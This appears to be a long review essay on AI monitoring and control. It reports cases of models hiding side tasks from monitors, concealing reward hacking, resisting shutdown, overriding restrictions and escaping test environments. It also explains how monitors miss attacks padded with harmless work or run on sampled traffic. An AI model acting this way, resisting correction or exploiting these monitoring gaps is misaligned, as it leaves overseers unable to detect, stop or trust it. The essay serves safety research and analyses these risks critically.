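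METR measured how much reading an agent's reasoning helps a monitor. It gave agents a main task, such as looking up an election result, and a side task to complete without alerting a monitor that was told only about the main one. METR set each monitor's threshold so that 5% of innocent runs triggered an alarm. When GPT-5 succeeded at the side task, monitors caught it 52% of the time on average from its outputs alone, and 80% when they could also read its reasoning. (The summary of METR's post gives the gain as over 50 percentage points, which does not match these figures.) The reasoning made much less difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of it, or because monitors usually caught that model anyway.

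The experiment was small, with six main tasks and nine side tasks, and nobody had trained the agents to conceal anything. Even GPT-5 often acted very suspiciously. A model that was good at hiding would probably evade the monitors more often. METR also found that when monitors could not see the agents' reasoning, more capable agents evaded detection more often and more capable monitors caught more. This makes it harder for a company to rely on an older, more trusted model to monitor its newest one.

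Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity "fragile". Training that rewards only correct final answers does not specifically encourage readable reasoning, and training against a monitor's verdicts can teach a model to hide its intentions. New designs might let models reason at length using internal numbers, without writing anything. The paper recommends that developers measure how easy their models are to monitor, publish the results, and consider returning to an earlier version of a model if the results get worse.

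Results since then have been mixed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers, often made reasoning easier to monitor at first, but the gains then levelled off or reversed. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of training a model to reason more briefly, which saves money. An AI judge rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the average score on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

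They then tried to reverse the damage by rewarding reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict. For each prompt *x*, the model produces several pairs of reasoning *z* and output *o*. Each pair earns the reward

r = (1 / length of o) × [log p(o | x, z) − log (average of p(o | x, zₖ) over all the samples)]

Suppose there are four samples, and one output has a probability of 0.8 given its own reasoning but 0.2 given each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the bracket is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output were equally likely whatever the reasoning, the bracket would be zero, because the reasoning would give a monitor no information about the output. The method also penalises changes in what the model does after a given piece of reasoning, which reduces the benefit of using a private code.

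This recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on the science questions, but only 24% on competition mathematics. On the science questions, it also kept 80% of the saving in length. The researchers also tried it on a small model that had learned to cheat at programming tasks and conceal the cheating. At first, a monitor flagged 1.4% of the cheating and 2.9% of everything else, so a flag was evidence that the work was honest. After the extra training, it flagged 37.4% of the cheating and 3.9% of everything else. That is a large improvement, but the monitor still missed most of the cheating.

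OpenAI says that its models' reasoning is generally easy to monitor today, but warns that tests could overestimate how easy it is if agents learned to change their reasoning when they knew someone was watching. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to base a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) on this kind of monitoring. The reasoning must stay readable, or another model must be able to translate it, and the model must be unable to cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down.

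### Internal activations

A model's activations are the numbers that pass between its layers as it works. A detector built from them is usually called a probe. To build one, researchers record the activations on examples of harmful and harmless behaviour, then look for weights *w* and a constant *b* that make the score *w · h + b* high when the activations *h* come from a harmful example. The probe flags any score above a threshold. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. The first check in the newest classifier system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Anthropic is a probe of this kind.

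In principle, a probe could detect an intention that does not appear in the text. But because it learns from examples, it may learn to recognise a topic instead of an intention. A high score also gives a human reviewer little information to act on. *Rogue AI Agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats conventional monitoring as useful and examines whether internal signals reveal anything it misses in high-stakes decisions.

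Anwar and colleagues found that their training helped probes, as well as monitors that read the reasoning, predict unsafe behaviour better on three benchmarks. This is encouraging for probes, but it also suggests that the two kinds of monitor depend partly on the same information and could fail together. Korbak and colleagues expect that interpretability will need further breakthroughs to become a reliable tool for overseeing agents.

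### Anomalies, calibration and hidden functions

The monitors described so far look for particular kinds of bad behaviour. Anomaly detection instead learns what normal cases look like and flags whatever departs from them, so it might catch new forms of misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues considered it essential because malicious users have an incentive to try something new. They also reported that detectors for large images could not reliably flag random noise as unusual. A more basic difficulty is that unusual requests are not necessarily dangerous. A detector may flag a chemist's harmless question about an obscure compound but miss a thief's request for a convincing email because it looks like thousands of others.

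A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if it predicts a 70% chance of rain on many days, it rains on 70% of them. Calibration helps the people overseeing a model judge when to trust it and when to override it. Monitors need calibration too. In one of METR's runs, a monitor put the probability of a hidden side task at 3%, below the alarm threshold of 12%. METR chose that threshold by looking at how the monitor scored innocent runs, which is safer than assuming that the monitor's probabilities are calibrated.

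Hidden functions are abilities or behaviours that ordinary use doesn't reveal. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a face recognition system that controls the door to a building and lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. An attacker can plant this kind of hidden function, called a backdoor, by changing the model directly or by adding a few altered examples to its training data. Other hidden abilities arise without an attacker. Larger versions of GPT-3, for example, learned some arithmetic without being explicitly taught it.

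Looking for hidden functions is often closer to evaluation than to monitoring, because developers can scan a model before anyone uses it. They can test their methods by planting a function and checking whether the search finds it, as Anthropic did with the bug-planting model. In an earlier Anthropic exercise, a fully automated audit identified concerning behaviour in 7 of 10 models that had been instructed to behave oddly. Such exercises measure recall, the share of dangerous cases that a detector flags, but only for the kinds of function that the testers thought to plant.

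### Rare dangers and false alarms

When danger is rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its recall is high. Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and a detector has 95% recall and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Each day it flags about 9.5 dangerous sessions and 10,000 harmless ones. A second check, with 90% recall and a false alarm rate of 1%, then examines only the flagged sessions. The last column assumes a person spends ten minutes on each remaining session and works eight hours a day.

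| | Dangerous sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of flags that are real | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 9.5 | 10,000 | About 1 in 1,050 | About 210 |
| After the second check | 8.6 | 100 | About 1 in 13 | 2 or 3 |

The second check saves an enormous amount of labour but adds about one missed case a day. Because it examines only a thousandth of the traffic, it could cost a thousand times as much per session as the first check and only double the total computing bill.

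These figures assume that the two checks make their mistakes independently. But a harmless session that mentions a dangerous virus may be flagged by both checks for that reason. If the second check wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless sessions that the first check flagged, instead of 1%, reviewers would face 2,000 false alarms a day. A second check of this kind also can't catch dangerous sessions that the first one missed. About 1.5 dangerous sessions get through each day, or more than 500 a year. To catch those, a developer would have to run another detector on all the traffic, which would add more false alarms.

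Summary scores can obscure how many false alarms a monitor would raise. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* mainly uses the product of recall and the share of harmless cases that a monitor correctly leaves alone. The first check above scores 0.95 × 0.999, or 0.949. A detector with the same recall and a 5% false alarm rate scores 0.903, which looks only slightly worse, but it would flag 500,000 harmless sessions a day. METR used a 5% rate in its experiment, which is fine for testing whether reasoning helps a monitor but not for estimating how well the monitor would work on a busy public service.

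Anthropic faced this problem in practice in 2026, when it searched old records for cases in which its models had reached the internet during tests. Anthropic says it reviewed roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs such as web addresses flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude then reviewed those, which human reviewers could not have done alone. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about, or one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. Finding those four again is a good sign about recall, but four is a very small sample, and nobody knows how many other incidents there were to find.

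### How developers watch their own agents

AI companies increasingly use agents for their own research and programming, where a harmful model could do unusual damage. METR studied agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

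Most of the monitoring inside these companies is asynchronous: it examines actions after they happen. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had one monitor that read the model's reasoning and outputs, and another that also read the prompts. Together they covered most agent use. A further stage discarded about 95% of the second monitor's flags and summarised the most worrying cases. Researchers reviewed about 50 records a week across both monitors.

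In Anthropic's tests, the first monitor flagged 96% of sabotage attempts selected for stealth, but only 72% of artificial examples of harmful reasoning. It also flagged 1.2% of real internal traffic. The other monitor caught 87% of cases in a difficult benchmark. This fell to 63% when testers put a long stretch of harmless work before the bad behaviour, and to 32% when they also added more harmless work after it. Anthropic notes that this last test is less realistic, because it runs the monitor many times during one long record. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system and found one strategy that got past the monitor almost every time.

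The most important measure of monitoring is how many dangerous cases reach a person. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag artificial attacks but not how often those attacks get through the later filters. The criticism is mostly fair, though Anthropic did run one such test. It hid five attack records in a day's traffic, and four came through the second stage. With only five cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 99%.

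Google DeepMind has tried a similar system on a million coding tasks. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) reports that most flagged events came from agents misunderstanding a request or being too eager to fulfil it, with no hostile intent. The company judges its monitoring by recall, coverage (the share of traffic monitored) and time to response.

### From a warning to a prevented catastrophe

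The argument that monitoring lowers catastrophic risk assumes that the danger leaves a trace, that a monitor detects the trace, that it does so early enough for someone to act, and that someone does act on the warning. If any of these assumptions fails, monitoring doesn't prevent the harm.

Harm that takes many steps to cause is the most likely to leave a trace. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst risks, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, are of this kind, but they expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models become able to do more in their activations. Some harmful behaviour leaves little trace. Anthropic believes its monitoring would catch most kinds of misconduct by a coding agent, except for strategic sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse work than it could. Deliberately weak safety research may look just like an honest failure.

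A monitor can detect a trace only in the traffic it checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company's classifiers had not run on those conversations for eleven months, so their recall on that traffic was zero, however accurate they were. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that name, points out that the cyber incidents behind the company's higher estimate of misalignment risk all happened where it sampled only 0.2% of traffic. If the company samples exchanges independently at that rate, a monitor has about an 18% chance of reading at least one exchange from an incident of 100.

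Repeated attacks would give the monitor more chances to catch a model, and Anthropic argues that a model that attacked at all would probably do so more than once. It reasons that even if a model attacked at the rate most likely to produce exactly one attack, it would more probably attack either never or at least twice. This is correct, but mostly because the model might never attack. With many independent opportunities, the chances at that rate are about 37% for no attack, 37% for exactly one and 26% for two or more. Among models that attack at all, 58% would do so only once. Two or more attacks become likelier than exactly one only if the model averages more than about 1.26 attacks, so the argument is weak for a model that is patient and very selective.

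The objection that warnings come too late has plenty of support. The coding agent in the first section erased a company's database in nine seconds. One of the four incidents that Anthropic found in its old records took place in January 2026, and the company identified it only in August. Shah and Flynn accept delayed review for low-risk actions that people can undo, but say that high-risk ones require real-time blocking. Anthropic likewise describes its delayed monitoring as a defence against threats "that we can recover from", which leaves out the worst catastrophes.

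After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to escape from a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Where the classifier applies, it largely answers the objection that monitoring comes too late, but a false alarm now interrupts legitimate work. Even so, Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the system can have the model try again.

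Reviewers can mistake real warnings for false alarms. In 2026, Anthropic found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags on faulty training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned of "alarm fatigue", which the base rates help explain, since a reviewer who has seen a thousand false alarms will expect the next one to be false as well. Filters can also screen out real warnings. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, and Anthropic's monitor flagged both incidents, but its second stage passed neither on to a person.

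CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that in one of the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, an agent's harmful attempt failed when the maintainer of an outside software project, who had no part in the monitoring, rejected its code. The institute is now introducing real-time monitoring.

Detection can help prevent harm by prompting a response, but it is not enough on its own. In the risk equation, blocking an action reduces exposure, and retraining a model after a warning reduces the hazard. The evidence that monitoring protects against harm is strongest for harms that develop slowly, happen repeatedly or can be undone. It is much weaker for a single fast, irreversible act by a model that can evade detection.

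### Monitoring as surveillance

A system that can search 10 million conversations a day for signs of a bioweapon can also search them for political dissent. Many monitors are language models that follow written instructions, so someone could redirect one by editing a paragraph. Even a monitor with a narrow purpose intrudes on innocent people's privacy. In the example above, reviewers would read about 100 harmless sessions a day after the second check, or 36,500 a year, and some would concern illness, crime or other private matters.

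The objection is weaker against monitoring a company's own agents, although Anthropic's monitors also read the prompts that its employees write. It is strongest against searching for patterns across users, because the company must keep conversations and link them to people. Automatic checks can limit the intrusion by discarding unflagged sessions before anyone sees them, and rules can restrict what the monitors look for. Both safeguards work only as long as the company, and any government with power over it, keep them in place.

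A lower false alarm rate improves both privacy and safety, since fewer innocent people have their conversations read. Wider coverage improves safety but reduces privacy. To close the gap in its bioweapon monitoring, Anthropic had to run classifiers on traffic it had not previously checked with them, and a company that wants to catch a plot divided among many accounts has to know more about all of its users.

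## Control: four meanings of the word and the case for each

When a monitor flags an agent's action, something has to block the action. Developers can also make the agent less inclined to attempt such actions. Researchers call both kinds of work "control". They use the word in at least four senses, so a system can be under control in one sense and dangerously out of control in another.

Writers also disagree about what "loss of control" means. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveyed definitions and found them too varied to produce a common one. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which covers the risk of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a newer definition from the *International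 AI Safety Report*, under which AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A model that reliably obeys a terrorist fits neither definition, because a human can still direct it.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even authors who discuss loss of control at length rarely define control. The paper defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, control always belongs to somebody and exists at some level. A firm can lose control of one agent while its managers still achieve everything they care about. People can also lose some control over their lives because of AI far weaker than a superintelligence (a system much more capable than any human).

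### Four definitions

In the Center for AI Safety course, "control" means alignment. Hendrycks and Mazeika say it should reduce power-seeking tendencies, dishonesty and hazardous goals.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) uses "control" in the engineering sense of "managing or regulating a running system's behaviour", often through a feedback loop. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and then measures again. With an AI agent, a monitor does the measuring, and an intervention such as blocking an action takes the place of the switch. This meaning can be called "feedback control".

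Li, Feng and Sun (2026) argue in *Position* that AI safety requires effective controllability, which is a property of the system. A controllable system stays "reliably interruptible, overridable, redirectable, and constrainable" when someone with authority gives the signal, and works normally the rest of the time. People apply feedback control to a system, and controllability determines whether that control has any effect.

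Many researchers use "AI control" to mean safety that doesn't depend on trusting the AI. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* argues that companies need measures that "prevent unacceptably bad outcomes, even if the AIs are misaligned" and are deliberately trying to defeat those measures. Google DeepMind (2026) starts the plan for its own agents from the same possibility, and compares the approach to a driving instructor who trusts the student but has a second set of controls. In Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), Google DeepMind's Rohin Shah called alignment the first line of defence and asked how to limit the harm if it fails.

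### Four systems that test the definitions

A model that orders medicines for a hospital might have the goal of helping patients and usually order the right drugs, but ignore every instruction to stop. This model is aligned, except that its developers presumably wanted it to accept correction. It is not under control in any of the other senses. If a faulty record led it to order the wrong dose, the staff could not stop the order.

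A hostile model on a sealed computer is safe but not trustworthy if it cannot reach the outside world or manipulate the people who read its output. Its operators can switch it off, but they may have no way to make it do honest work, so it is only partly controllable.

Another model shuts down promptly on request but plans attacks for a malicious owner. It is entirely controllable, and the owner can watch and correct it freely. Whether it is aligned depends on whose intentions count. Safety without trust does not help here, because the danger comes from the person running the safeguards.

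The last model designs nuclear reactors using reasoning that no human can follow. Its overseers may be able to halt it at any moment, but they don't know when they should, and they can't tell whether its aims are good.

| System | Alignment | Feedback control | Controllability | Safety without trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning, but nobody can stop it | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Ill-meaning, but safely confined | No | Yes, if people watch and correct it | Partly | Yes |
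| Accepts shutdown, but serves a malicious owner | Only with the owner's aims | Yes, for the owner | Yes, for the owner | No |
| Too capable for its overseers to judge | Unknown | No | Perhaps, but people don't know when to use it | Only if the limits hold without anyone judging its work |

None of the four systems passes every test. The reactor designer is the hardest case because nearly every kind of control depends on someone understanding what the model is doing.

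### Making the model itself less dangerous

Alignment reduces the hazard in the risk equation. It would protect people even when the monitors are off or too slow to catch the agent, because an aligned agent would not try to take over a server, for example. Two of the main goals of alignment research are reducing power-seeking and improving honesty.

Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power or access, so a competent agent has a reason to gather them even if nobody asked it to. Hendrycks describes research on giving models an incentive to avoid gaining more power than they need. One method is to penalise power during training. Suppose the penalty is half a point per unit of access, and an agent can earn 10 points with the 2 units its task requires or 11 points with 8 units. After the penalty, the 2-unit plan scores 9 and the 8-unit plan scores 7. But if a more capable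 agent could earn 20 points with 8 units, that plan would score 16 and the penalty would no longer deter it. Hendrycks predicts this kind of problem, because models gain more from seeking power as they become more capable.

The example also assumes that access can be divided into discrete units. When Hendrycks's post appeared, researchers were still working out how to classify and estimate a model's power. The post suggests that models might eventually predict how much power a task needs before an agent begins it, or detect other agents acquiring more than they need.

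Another objection is commercial: a model that avoids power is less useful, especially in war, and the post suggests that no military would want one without international coordination. A more sweeping criticism is that nothing can overcome the drive for power. Thorstad's argument about self-preservation in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also weakens this claim. Staying in operation may help an agent reach one of its goals, but it may have other goals, such as respecting what people want, that count against staying on. What the agent does depends on all its goals and their weights, which the general argument does not specify.

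Honesty is a narrower target than truthfulness, since a model that sincerely reports a mistaken belief is honest but wrong. Researchers chose honesty because training a model to be right about more things would mostly make it more capable.

An honest model would be safer because a hostile plan probably requires deception. The model would have to behave well until people could no longer correct it, and if it couldn't lie, they could ask about its plans. Hendrycks's post concedes that the early studies goaded models into lying in contrived situations, and that the resulting tools were fragile. A more troubling criticism in the post is that selecting for models that are both powerful and honest might produce models that are unaware of their own tendency to gain the upper hand, and so would sincerely deny planning to do so.

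### Oversight of stronger systems by weaker ones

Feedback control lowers risk by correcting mistakes before they do much damage, but only if somebody recognises them as mistakes. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task", according to a definition quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

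*The Science of Trustworthy AI*, a 2026 research agenda from the funder Schmidt Sciences, separates two uses of oversight. During training, the overseer's judgements shape what a model learns, which makes oversight a means of alignment. Once the model is running, the overseer has to check or limit what it does, which is feedback control. A technique could work in one setting and fail in the other.

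*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes several approaches. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a weaker judge, and each has an incentive to expose the other's errors. Researchers hope the judge will find it easier to follow the dispute than to solve the problem unaided. Another approach is to supervise each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer, which has given better results in mathematics. Developers can also write principles for an AI system to use when giving feedback, which replaces some human judgement.

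If the gap in ability is too wide for any of this, people could oversee a slightly stronger system, which would oversee a still stronger one, and so on. If a chain has five links and each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works only about 59% of the time. Shorter steps might make each link more reliable, but the chain would need more of them.

*Comprehension Audits* reports progress in limited settings but finds no documented case of a leading company using these protocols in production. Bengio and colleagues say, however, that developers increasingly rely on AI to oversee other AI inside their own organisations, including for safety evaluations, and that nobody has verified that the overseers are aligned.

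Human overseers have weaknesses of their own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's tests, in which current models could sway human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. The reviewers also argue that a company under pressure to be productive has an incentive to weaken its oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight a company needs and what it achieves. A company with enough experts and tools can still have a large gap if it decides that using them costs too much.

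Bengio and colleagues also warn, unusually for a safety research agenda, that better oversight techniques could let companies build systems beyond what humans can reliably monitor. They therefore caution against "safetywashing", or using safety to justify work that has no net benefit for safety. The worry is fair, particularly for oversight during training, because a better training signal on hard tasks also makes a model better at those tasks.

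### Stopping, overriding and redirecting

Controllability is useful because it does not depend on knowing why something has gone wrong. A reliable stop command works whether the model has bad aims, is confused or has been hijacked by an attacker. In the risk equation, it shortens people's exposure to all three problems.

The usual worry is that an agent with a goal will resist shutdown. Thorstad explains a 2024 theorem by Elliott Thornley that makes this precise. Someone presses the agent's shutdown button with probability *g* if the agent leaves it alone, but the agent can lower that probability to *f* by interfering. Suppose that the agent values continuing at 10 and shutdown at 4, with *g* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, and interfering is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4. An agent that preferred shutdown would instead try to press the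 button itself. These numbers are only an example, but the proof does assume, among other things, that the agent is indifferent to the tampering itself.

Thorstad replies with the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat it, but its preference changes once its owner objects. An agent might likewise prefer to continue until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop.

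Uncertainty about what a human wants can also make an agent more willing to stop. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites a mathematical model of this, the off-switch game, in which the agent's willingness depends on how unsure it is. Suppose the agent's plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting without permission is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the human can tell whether the plan is good and vetoes it only when it is bad, deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. But if the human cannot judge the plan and approves it at random half the time, deferring is worth only 0.5, so the agent does better by going ahead. The incentive to accept correction therefore fails for the reactor designer, whose overseers need it most.

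Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but how often they do so depends heavily on their instructions. Thorstad discusses a study in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger their shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown and kept answering in 88–95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown above every other instruction. In a separate test, a Google DeepMind team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down.

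Thorstad argues that such results fall well short of showing that AI systems would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, because no serious harm was at stake in the experiment, and a model that cared at all about people would have a strong reason to stop if it were. This is right about a model that understands the situation, but less reassuring about one that doesn't. The agent that destroyed a live database had mistaken it for a test copy, and a well-meaning agent with a similar false belief would see no reason to stop.

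Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, removed some of the ambiguity from such tests. They inserted stop requests into recordings of 150 software tasks and gave seven models a tool for checking that a request came from the real operator. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to stop 0.8%, 3.6% or 1.4% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. The highest failure rate for a single model on one set was 11.7%, by the open model Qwen 3.8 27B. On the tasks from real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. When Kimi K3 was told to stop in a warning about its budget, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

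On one set of tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to stop in 0% of tests with the checking tool and 23% without it. In another test without the tool, the researchers hid a fake stop request in data that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed it 26 times out of 32, and Fable 5 once. An agent that can't tell who is giving an order will tend either to ignore some real orders or to obey some false ones. If it obeys false ones, a person who can plant text in a file could switch off an agent that others depend on.

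A company can end the program that runs an agent without the agent's agreement, as long as the company controls the computers and knows about every copy. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* points out that corrigibility, as originally described, includes passing a shutdown on to any subsystems the agent has created. It also points out that limited tests of individual agents do not guarantee that people can correct the system as a whole. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a system capable enough to resist correction can ever be corrigible.

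Li and colleagues conclude that controllability should be a separate goal of safety research. They want systems to have a clear order of authority, stop in time, and enforce limits while running instead of relying on training. The limits should also hold throughout long tasks, and the system should keep records that people can inspect. To show that current agents fall short, they gave an agent running on GPT-5.2 900 risky tasks with explicit restrictions. It failed to yield in 63% of them, and two kinds of add-on safeguard reduced this only to 58% and 59%. Agents often acknowledged a restriction, then looked for another way to reach the same forbidden result.

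Some of the 63% may reflect a weak ability to refuse harmful requests, which is a robustness problem, rather than a failure to stop on command. Li and colleagues generated the candidate tasks with jailbreak techniques and measured failure by "attack success rate", a familiar metric in jailbreak research. They also haven't built the full framework they recommend, so their results show that two add-ons did little, but not that the recommended design would do better.

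Li and colleagues also discuss the objection that better alignment would be enough to make agents yield. They reply that alignment shapes what a system usually does, while controllability matters when that behavior isn't good enough. The hospital model supports this reply. A harder problem is that a controllable system may stop too often or need more human attention. Thorstad argues that existing technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance. Li and colleagues accept that controllability has drawbacks but think they are justified where failures would be irreversible.

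### The argument for safety without trust

The argument for safety without trust has three premises: developers can't yet verify that a model is aligned, people need useful work from unverified models anyway, and the models are still limited enough for external safeguards to contain them. If all three are true, it makes sense to plan as though the model were hostile and build safeguards that would still prevent it from causing a disaster.

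The premise about verification is well supported. Bengio and colleagues report that models can now often detect when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. The need for useful work is partly a matter of choice, since the safest option with an untrustworthy model is not to run it. Proponents expect companies to run such models anyway, and many hope that early models will help align later ones.

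As for the limits on models' abilities, Redwood Research thinks companies could meet its standard without a fundamental research breakthrough, at least for the first AI systems useful enough to transform the world. If true, this is a large advantage over alignment. But according to *Comprehension Audits*, nobody has yet demonstrated a complete safety case of this kind for a powerful model that might be misaligned.

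This approach reduces exposure to the hazard without changing the hazard itself, mainly by restricting what the model can reach. It calls for research on permissions, monitoring, and the ways a hostile model could do harm. Much of this comes from ordinary security, because companies already must guard against dishonest employees. An important difference, Fortune notes, is that AI agents might act far faster and on a larger scale than any employee.

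### Does it address the main danger?

John Wentworth's 2025 post *The case against AI control research* accepts that early AI systems might scheme, or secretly work against their developers. Wentworth considers 2–20% a sensible estimate of the chance that they do so successfully. He objects to control research because he thinks most of the danger comes from superintelligence that comes later.

Wentworth thinks the most likely path to disaster is that a company asks an early model how to align a superintelligence and gets an answer that looks fine but is wrong. The model produces this "slop", as Wentworth calls it, without plotting anything. People can't check the answer safely, because the real test would be to build the dangerous system. Confining the early model would not improve its answer.

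Wentworth's objection is strong for people who expect superintelligence to be almost certainly fatal, but much weaker for everyone else. A commenter on the post assumed a 10% risk from early systems and a 99% risk from superintelligence. The chance of surviving both is then 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%, and removing the early risk would raise it only to 1%. If the later risk were 20% instead, removing the early risk would raise the chance of survival from 72% to 80%.

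Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of safety without trust, called the post a reasonable account of the approach's main limitations but considered it "quite robustly good" to stop early systems from escaping or sabotaging research on a massive scale. Eight months later, Wentworth remarked that the two had identified their disagreement without really debating it. Wentworth expects scheming by early systems to be either unlikely or fairly easy to fix, and Shlegeris does not. Another commenter gave what may be the better reply, that getting careful safety research out of early systems might require solving both problems. A model that sabotages alignment research also produces answers that look fine but are wrong.

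Proponents concede that these measures would fail against a vastly superhuman system. The measures rely on people and weaker, more trusted models to keep watch, so the gap in ability has to stay small. One defender proposes using the time before the gap grows too large to develop trustworthy models that can take over safety research from humans but are not themselves superintelligent. That plan is coherent, but someone has to notice when the gap is becoming too large. *Comprehension Audits* points out that control techniques provide no way to decide when the risks of automated AI research have become excessive. Successful control could even hide the problem because, as another commenter worried, preventing small disasters also prevents the alarm they would have caused.

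Another worry is that companies will treat these measures as permission to use models they should not trust. If scheming would otherwise make a model useless, these measures make it profitable, and the company can use it to build superintelligence as easily as to work on safety. Shlegeris replied that this objection applies to anything that gives developers more options. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether giving them this option is good.

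Whether control reduces risk depends on what companies would do without it. If they would hold back, outside measures could increase the risk by leading them to go ahead. If they would go ahead regardless, the measures make a bad situation safer. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2026 developers use their internal models throughout their organisations, including to develop new ones. This suggests that they are not holding back, which for now favours the proponents of control. Some critics still want the proponents to campaign for a pause as well. Redwood Research's supporters reply that they have never presented control as a complete plan, and that they tell companies to be very wary of building wildly superintelligent systems.

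One of these critics also sees a "potential moral horror" in a vast apparatus for extracting work from AI systems that don't share our aims. A defender replied that the techniques are wrong only if it is wrong to frustrate a system's desire to take over. That reply seems incomplete if such systems have other interests, although a system without any interests would not raise the problem.

### Controllable by whom?

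Making a model more controllable gives more power to whoever controls it. If that person wants to commit mass murder, a model they can override at any moment is more dangerous than one that sometimes refuses. The problem is especially serious for models that anyone can download, because the user is then the only authority over the model.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. According to the paper, designing agents that defer to the right people but still refuse to assist misuse is an unsolved problem. A technical test can show that an order came from the account holder, as the signature tool in *ShutdownMod* did, but not that the account holder has any right to give it.

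Part of the conflict disappears if the power to stop a model is separate from the power to redirect it. A model could refuse to help with an attack but always agree to shut down, since in most settings an unnecessary shutdown does far less harm than a malicious new task. Such a model would protect people from a bad owner, and unlike the hospital model, it could still be stopped. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend a separation of duties, so that nobody can control or misuse a system alone. A company could let many employees halt a model but require several to agree before anyone changes its aims. Neither safeguard would hold against an owner with full access, who can retrain the model until it no longer refuses and can ignore the company's rules about who must agree.

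## Whether the three fields do separate jobs

Hendrycks and Mazeika matched each field to one factor of the risk equation. Robustness research lowers vulnerability, monitoring research lowers exposure, and alignment research, which the Center for AI Safety course called "control", makes a model's inherent hazards rarer and less severe. Systemic safety can lower all three factors. In the talk *Surveying Safety Research Directions* (2023), Hendrycks repeated the mapping and described alignment as what keeps a model safe if other techniques fail.

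Suppose that people make 100 serious attempts a year to misuse AI for mass harm. Monitoring fails to catch 20% of them in time, and 10% of those succeed:

100 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 2 disasters a year

Halving any one of the three numbers leaves one disaster a year, and halving all three leaves one every four years. If the real world worked like this, three research teams could each work on reducing one number without consulting the others.

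However, the example doesn't fit the mapping well. The 100 attempts come from people, and aligning a model does not reduce the number of people who want to misuse it. Training the model to refuse their requests makes their attempts less likely to succeed, which lowers vulnerability. Alignment lowers the hazard only when the model itself is the source of danger, and Hendrycks and Mazeika limit their claim to such "inherent model hazards".

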